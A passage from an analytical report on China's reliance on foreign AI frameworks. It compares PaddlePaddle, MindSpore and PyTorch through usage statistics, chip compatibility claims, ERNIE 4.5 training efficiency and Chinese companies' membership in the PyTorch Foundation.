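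Engineers next have to adapt the compiler, which fuses operators, to the new chip's instructions and work out which combinations of operators run well. Without this step, the program can still run one operator at a time, but it loses much of the benefit of the compiler in version 3.0.

Large models also need many chips to work together. Suppose a second chip holds another training example, with *x* = 2 and the same right answer, 5. Its prediction is 4, so its gradient is 2 × (4 − 5) × 2 = −4. The two chips must exchange their gradients and average them, which gives (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, both change *w* from 2 to 1.9. If each chip used only its own gradient, one would set *w* to 1.4 and the other to 2.4, and they would no longer hold the same model. In real training, thousands of chips may exchange billions of gradients at every step, and slow communication leaves expensive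 chips idle.

Engineers test all of this by comparing each kernel's output with a trusted result, allowing for small rounding differences, and then running whole models. Long training runs are a harder test because small errors can build up and hardware can fail partway through.

Running each of five frameworks on each of six types of chip takes 5 × 6 = 30 separate ports. If they all shared one interface, it would take at most 5 + 6 = 11 adapters, one for each framework and one for each chip. Adding a seventh chip would then take one more adapter instead of five more ports. The standard operator interfaces that CAICT has recommended are attractive for this reason. They would reduce the work by less than this, however, because each chip would still need well-tuned kernels behind its adapter. An interface that suits every chip may also leave out the features that make one of them fast.

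### What Chinese chips can do with PaddlePaddle

In July 2026, Moore Threads reported that its MTT S5000, a card for both training and running models, had passed PaddlePaddle's "Level III" compatibility test and that 91% of PaddlePaddle's operators had been adapted for MUSA. According to 杨 (2026), in *摩尔线程全功能GPU获百度飞桨III级兼容性认证*, this gives a stable basis for language models, text recognition, recommender systems and several kinds of image analysis. Moore Threads, the source of this information, had an interest in good publicity.

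The 91% is a share of operators, not models. If a model used 20 operators picked at random, the chance that all of them were among the 91% would be only about 15% (0.91 to the 20th power). The chance is much higher for real models because they mostly use common operators, which engineers usually adapt first. But a model that needs even one missing operator still requires extra work.

The percentage also does not measure speed. An operator can give correct results but run slowly, and if it has no kernel for the chip, the framework may run it on the computer's ordinary processor. Suppose the affected operators normally take 2% of the running time and become 50 times slower. The job then takes 0.98 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 times as long. The report on Moore Threads does not give speeds or the number of cards, so it offers little evidence about training a large model across thousands of cards.

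Baidu has better evidence of scale for its own Kunlun chips. Shen Dou, who heads its cloud business, said in May 2026 that the company had delivered several clusters of 10,000 P800 chips since the start of 2025. In November he put total sales at more than 30 Kunlun clusters, without giving their sizes. 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026) reports both statements. It also says that the newer M100 chip, for running trained models, is already on sale, and that the M300, which is meant for training too, is due in 2027. A system that links 1,024 chips is due the same year and is supposed to support training models with 5 trillion parameters.

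In September 2026 Baidu announced that its existing Tianchi system, which connects many chips tightly into one unit, was domestic at every layer. It also published the system's design specifications, including those for power supply, cooling and connections. Securities Times's *百度智能云天池超节点实现全栈国产，六大模块规范全面开放* (2026) reports that the purpose was to help other Chinese chips move faster from single-card tests to working in a full system. An operator percentage does not measure that step. The planned 1,024-chip system may be less fully domestic, because people familiar with it told reporters that it would accept Intel and AMD processors as well as those from China's Hygon.

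Baidu's sales figures and its description of Tianchi are evidence that the company can sell and connect Chinese chips in large numbers. Neither mentions PaddlePaddle, however, and a customer who buys a Kunlun cluster may run another framework on it.

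## How dependent is China on foreign frameworks, and has PaddlePaddle changed that?

In 2019 most Chinese AI companies built their products on TensorFlow or PyTorch. Since then PaddlePaddle has come into use in Chinese industry, and Baidu has trained large language models with it. But several of China's biggest AI companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, are now putting their effort into PyTorch, and no published figures show PaddlePaddle displacing it.

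### Assessments from 2019 to 2025

In early November 2019, DigiChina found that PaddlePaddle trailed TensorFlow and PyTorch by a factor of 3 to 10 on various GitHub measures. Reliable usage figures were hard to find, so DigiChina also looked at informal signs. PaddlePaddle hardly appeared in online comparisons of the top frameworks, even those in Chinese. In one discussion on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, only PaddlePaddle's official account defended the framework.

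DigiChina thought this might matter little in the short term. But it found it hard to imagine China reaching the State Council's goal of "world-leading levels" in AI in the longer term while relying on foundational software from the United States. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET, told the South China Morning Post much the same on 22 November, in wording so close to DigiChina's that the two are better treated as one opinion.

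Nearly all small and medium-sized Chinese AI companies relied on frameworks from the United States, the South China Morning Post reported, and TensorFlow's list of users included JD.com, China Mobile and Meituan. SenseTime, a large AI company, had a framework called Parrots but kept it private. The newspaper interviewed Kuang Kaiming, an engineer whose Shanghai start-up had chosen TensorFlow and PyTorch for software that finds abnormalities in X-rays. He compared PaddlePaddle to a phone from a lesser-known brand, for which even a case or a charging cable is hard to find.

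Kai-Fu Lee, an AI scientist and venture capitalist, doubted that this dependence was a problem. In his book *AI Superpowers* he argued that the great breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened and that AI had entered an "age of implementation", in which the winners would be those who applied it best. If so, a Chinese company loses little by using an American framework. DigiChina disagreed. It saw progress in AI as a steady stream of medium-sized advances from laboratories that did basic research, so a country that only applied other people's results would always have to wait for the next advance.

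Later events support Lee's view on frameworks and DigiChina's on research. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) write in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek's models of late 2024 made China a contributor to the cutting edge of language models. DeepSeek achieved this partly through its own research, as DigiChina would have expected, but it did not need a Chinese framework. It published the code for running its V3 model in PyTorch.

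Chang and her co-authors at MERICS, a German think tank on China, conclude that Chinese users prefer global frameworks. They assess PaddlePaddle more favorably than DigiChina did, describing it as "relatively widely adopted in China, especially in industry" and noting that it comes with many trained models for typical industrial tasks. They give no figure for its adoption.

They also find that the Chinese government gives its heaviest support to chips and leaves frameworks to the big technology companies. DigiChina wrote in 2019 that Chinese researchers would have good reason to build their own platforms, whatever the cost, if the United States closed off its AI ecosystem. The United States restricted chips but left frameworks open, so China was never under as much pressure to replace PyTorch as it was to replace Nvidia. The restrictions don't fully explain the government's focus on chips,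 since China's main chip fund dates from 2014, before they began.

### What the usage figures measure

Most of the available figures are counts from GitHub. In the table, the 2019 numbers come from the South China Morning Post and the 2022 numbers from CAICT. A contributor is someone who has written at least one commit (a saved change to the code).

| Framework | Contributors, Nov 2019 | Contributors, Jan 2022 | Commits, Jan 2022 | Stars, Jan 2022 |
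|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | over 2,000 | 3,056 | 124,494 | 163,000 |
| PyTorch | over 1,000 | 2,137 | 43,390 | 53,700 |
| PaddlePaddle | 264 | 524 | 33,753 | 17,500 |
| MindSpore | not yet released | 267 | 37,308 | 2,700 |
| CNTK | – | 201 | 16,116 | 17,100 |

PaddlePaddle almost doubled its number of contributors in just over two years, but so did PyTorch, which had about four times as many as PaddlePaddle at both the start and the end of that period. PaddlePaddle gained on TensorFlow, which went from having almost eight times as many contributors as PaddlePaddle to about six times as many.

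Contributors are a small and unusual fraction of a framework's users, and commit counts are an even weaker guide to usage. MindSpore had almost as many commits as PyTorch but only an eighth of the contributors. That is about 140 commits per contributor, compared with 64 for PaddlePaddle and 20 for PyTorch, probably because a company's paid staff do most of the work on MindSpore and, to a lesser extent, on PaddlePaddle. Teams also differ in how finely they divide their changes into commits.

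GitHub stars are the most popular measure and probably the worst, because any user can star a project with one click and few people go back to remove a star. CAICT calls stars "a vivid reflection" of market share, but in its own table Microsoft's CNTK had only 400 fewer stars than PaddlePaddle, even though Microsoft had stopped actively developing CNTK in 2019.

CAICT cites 2021 data on research papers from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code. Of the papers that used a framework, 58.56% used PyTorch and 12.38% used TensorFlow, although TensorFlow had three times as many GitHub stars. All other frameworks, including PaddlePaddle, shared the remaining 29%. These figures cover researchers worldwide, so they are a poor guide to use in Chinese factories and banks, where PaddlePaddle is supposed to be strongest.

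CAICT's evidence about Chinese companies is a 2021 IDC survey of 350 developers at small and medium-sized businesses. More than 20% of them were familiar with PaddlePaddle. Even if IDC chose its sample at random, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. The larger problem is that many developers could be familiar with PaddlePaddle without ever having used it.

Baidu's own totals of PaddlePaddle developers have a similar weakness. If a total includes everyone who has ever registered, it can only rise, and a student who opened one lesson on AI Studio counts as much as an engineer who uses PaddlePaddle every day. A better measure would be the number of people who trained or ran a model with PaddlePaddle in the past month, excluding automated tests. That still wouldn't separate a hobbyist's experiment from a bank's fraud detector, so it would also help to know how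 many companies would have to rewrite code if PaddlePaddle disappeared.

### Two domestic frameworks

In January 2022, PaddlePaddle had more than six times as many stars on GitHub as MindSpore and about twice as many contributors. But MindSpore led on Gitee, China's largest code-hosting site, with 6,100 stars to PaddlePaddle's 3,600 and 774 contributors to PaddlePaddle's 561. It also had 2,400 forks, which are copies that developers make to change the code, while PaddlePaddle had 195. CAICT concluded that MindSpore was the most used framework in the Chinese open-source community.

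The figures don't fully support this conclusion. According to Chang and colleagues, Huawei moved MindSpore's development to Gitee, so its developers would be expected to be active there. PaddlePaddle has been hosted publicly on GitHub. Each framework led on the site that hosts it, and neither site shows how many people use a framework without taking part in its development.

In another test in 2025, Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, the site that ought to favour MindSpore most. They found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for TensorFlow and PyTorch, over fourteen times as many. Such searches also pick up abandoned projects and passing mentions, but these should affect all three names. Chang and colleagues judge that MindSpore has had little adoption beyond Huawei's own models and some early industrial users.

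The rivalry between PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore makes it harder for either to catch up with PyTorch. A framework becomes more useful as more people use it, but users of Chinese frameworks are split mainly between these two, with smaller communities around MegEngine, OneFlow and Jittor. A Chinese chip maker that wants to support domestic software has to write separate code for PaddlePaddle and MindSpore or choose between them. A merger would be awkward because Baidu and Huawei compete in cloud computing and AI chips, and each would give its rival influence over its software.

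### The best case for PaddlePaddle

Much of PaddlePaddle's following in industry comes from its ready-made models. A factory that wants to spot scratched parts, or an insurer that wants to read claim forms, needs a tool that works and may not care which framework it runs on. PaddleOCR, the text-reading tool, has become popular outside China for the same reason. But people who use it to read invoices rely mainly on Baidu's model. They don't need to learn to program in PaddlePaddle, and they can switch to another text reader fairly easily.

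Baidu's ERNIE models are stronger evidence of what the framework can do. Baidu used PaddlePaddle to train the ERNIE 4.5 family, ten models that it released as open source in mid-2025. The largest has 424 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) in total, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). The larger models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The main language model uses 47 billion of its 300 billion parameters at a time.

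Baidu reported a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of up to 47%. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines MFU as the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations. The rest is lost while chips wait for data, exchange results or repeat earlier steps to save memory.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token: two in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. With 47 billion active parameters, that makes 282 billion operations per token. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, uses Nvidia's peak figure for its H100 chip, 989 trillion operations a second. At 47% of that peak, a chip would process about 1,650 tokens a second, and 2,016 such chips would take about three and a half days to process a trillion tokens.

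Baidu's instructions for training the 300-billion-parameter model, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, call for at least 96 Nvidia H800s and include a script for 2,016 GPUs. Baidu does not link the 47% to either setup there, but it probably achieved that figure on H800s too. The H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek ran its V3 and R1 models on the same chip, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

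Slow connections especially hurt a mixture of experts, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. This makes 47% a good result. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's own training library, which works with PyTorch. The library trained DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture of experts, on 1,024 H100s at 368 trillion operations a second per chip, or about 37% of the peak. At 37%, Baidu would need more than 2,500 chips to do the work of 2,016, which is an important difference for a company that cannot buy all the chips it wants.

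The measure varies widely between training runs. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on H100s in a much smaller job, with 128 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300s, whose peak is more than twice as high and therefore harder to approach. The models also differ, so these numbers can't be used to rank the frameworks.

The number format also complicates these comparisons. Baidu's training code does some of its arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that these chips handle about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit format. *PithTrain* (2026) leaves MFU out of its FP8 results because the two formats have different peak speeds. If Baidu divided by the 16-bit peak, which is common practice, then measuring against the 8-bit peak would roughly halve its 47%. The comparison with Nvidia's library is fairer than the others because that run also used FP8.

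PaddlePaddle had achieved high utilisation before. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) reported 48.65% of peak performance for a language model with 146 billion parameters on 512 of Nvidia's older V100s. PaddlePaddle's developers also trained a version of ERNIE with 260 billion parameters on 1,920 NPUs, a type of AI processor, at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Each chip kept 91.7% of its speed as they increased the number of chips and the workload together. The laboratory is known for its Huawei machines, so this was probably an early case of PaddlePaddle training a very large model on Chinese chips.

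For ERNIE 4.5, Baidu documents Chinese chips mainly for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with much less data. Baidu's *Training Quick Start* for Kunlunxin chips requires at least 112 P800 cards for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and its *Training Quick Start* for Ascend chips requires at least 128 cards. Both guides list a minimum of 16 cards for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The published recipe for training the model from scratch still depends on Nvidia.

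Baidu has since released a successor, ERNIE 5.0. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes training it from scratch on text, images, video and audio together. The first author, Wang Haifeng, made the comparison with operating systems in 2019. ERNIE 4.5 remains the better test of PaddlePaddle because Baidu published the code and the hardware requirements.

All of these results come from Baidu, which makes the framework. Its engineers can fix PaddlePaddle when it fails, which most outside users cannot do. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B* page on Hugging Face offers the weights in both PaddlePaddle and PyTorch versions, which suggests that Baidu knows outside users prefer PyTorch.

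### Taking part in PyTorch

Huawei has its own framework and chips, but it still spends heavily on PyTorch. McMahon argues in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that Huawei has accepted it cannot replace CUDA with its own platform, CANN, in the near term. It has therefore tried to make its Ascend chips work with the software that developers already use. It also supports ONNX, an open format for moving trained models between frameworks and chips, so that customers can train a model on Nvidia hardware and run it on Ascend.

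This was easier once PyTorch no longer belonged to one American company. Meta (formerly Facebook) developed PyTorch, released it in 2017, and transferred it in 2022 to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. Huawei had been on the US Entity List for more than four years when it joined the foundation in October 2023 as a premier member, the highest level (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). According to McMahon, the existing premier members, who included Meta, Google and Nvidia, approved this unanimously, and Huawei gained a seat on the governing board.

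Alibaba Cloud had joined the PyTorch Foundation by June 2026, when the foundation welcomed it in a newsletter (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). In September the foundation presented it at a conference in Shanghai with two newer members, the chip maker Cambricon and the financial technology company Ant Group. Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Cambricon joined at the top level, now called Platinum, and Ant Group one level lower, at Gold. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each received one seat on the governing board and one on the technical advisory council.

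Alibaba's membership is also evidence of what leading Chinese developers use, because Alibaba makes Qwen, one of the most widely adopted families of open models. The company uses PyTorch to train and run models on large clusters, according to the PyTorch Foundation, and maintains its own version, which closely follows the main one. The Linux Foundation says more than 250 organisations in China contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, but that total covers several projects besides PyTorch, and an organisation may be counted for a single small correction.

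A board seat gives a company limited control over PyTorch, because the board sets the foundation's policies and general direction while PyTorch's maintainers decide which code goes in. The maintainers have long put Nvidia first. McMahon reports that they test and tune new operators on CUDA before anything else, and that a standard installation sets PyTorch up for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's plug-in for Ascend is kept outside the main code, so a change to PyTorch can break it without failing any automatic test. Developers on Zhihu complained of mismatched versions and gaps in testing.

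Huawei wants to bring Ascend into the main PyTorch project. Fred Li, who leads its open-source computing team, said in September 2026 that the company was still working toward "native development, native release, native distribution". Cambricon wants PyTorch to support all chips more evenly. If they succeed, a developer could move from Nvidia to a Chinese chip with few code changes.

Keeping PyTorch but moving to Huawei's Ascend chips would do more to reduce China's most pressing dependence than changing frameworks, which leaves CUDA and Nvidia's chips in place. A company that made this move would replace both and still rely on PyTorch, which is foreign but whose code it can legally copy.

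Supporting PyTorch on Chinese chips also makes PyTorch harder to leave. Each chip that works well with it gives developers one less reason to learn PaddlePaddle, and the engineers who maintain that support are not available to work on a domestic framework. The project also remains under an American foundation that must obey US sanctions, which have already led to the removal of several Russian maintainers from Linux. Huawei could lose its board seat in a future dispute even if it kept access to the code.

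But Chinese engineers who help build PyTorch also learn how it works inside, and Alibaba already runs its own version at scale. If the United States forced Chinese companies out of the project, engineers who know the code could continue developing the last public copy. Their version would gradually diverge from everyone else's, but the companies would not have to rewrite their models, as they would if they moved to PaddlePaddle.
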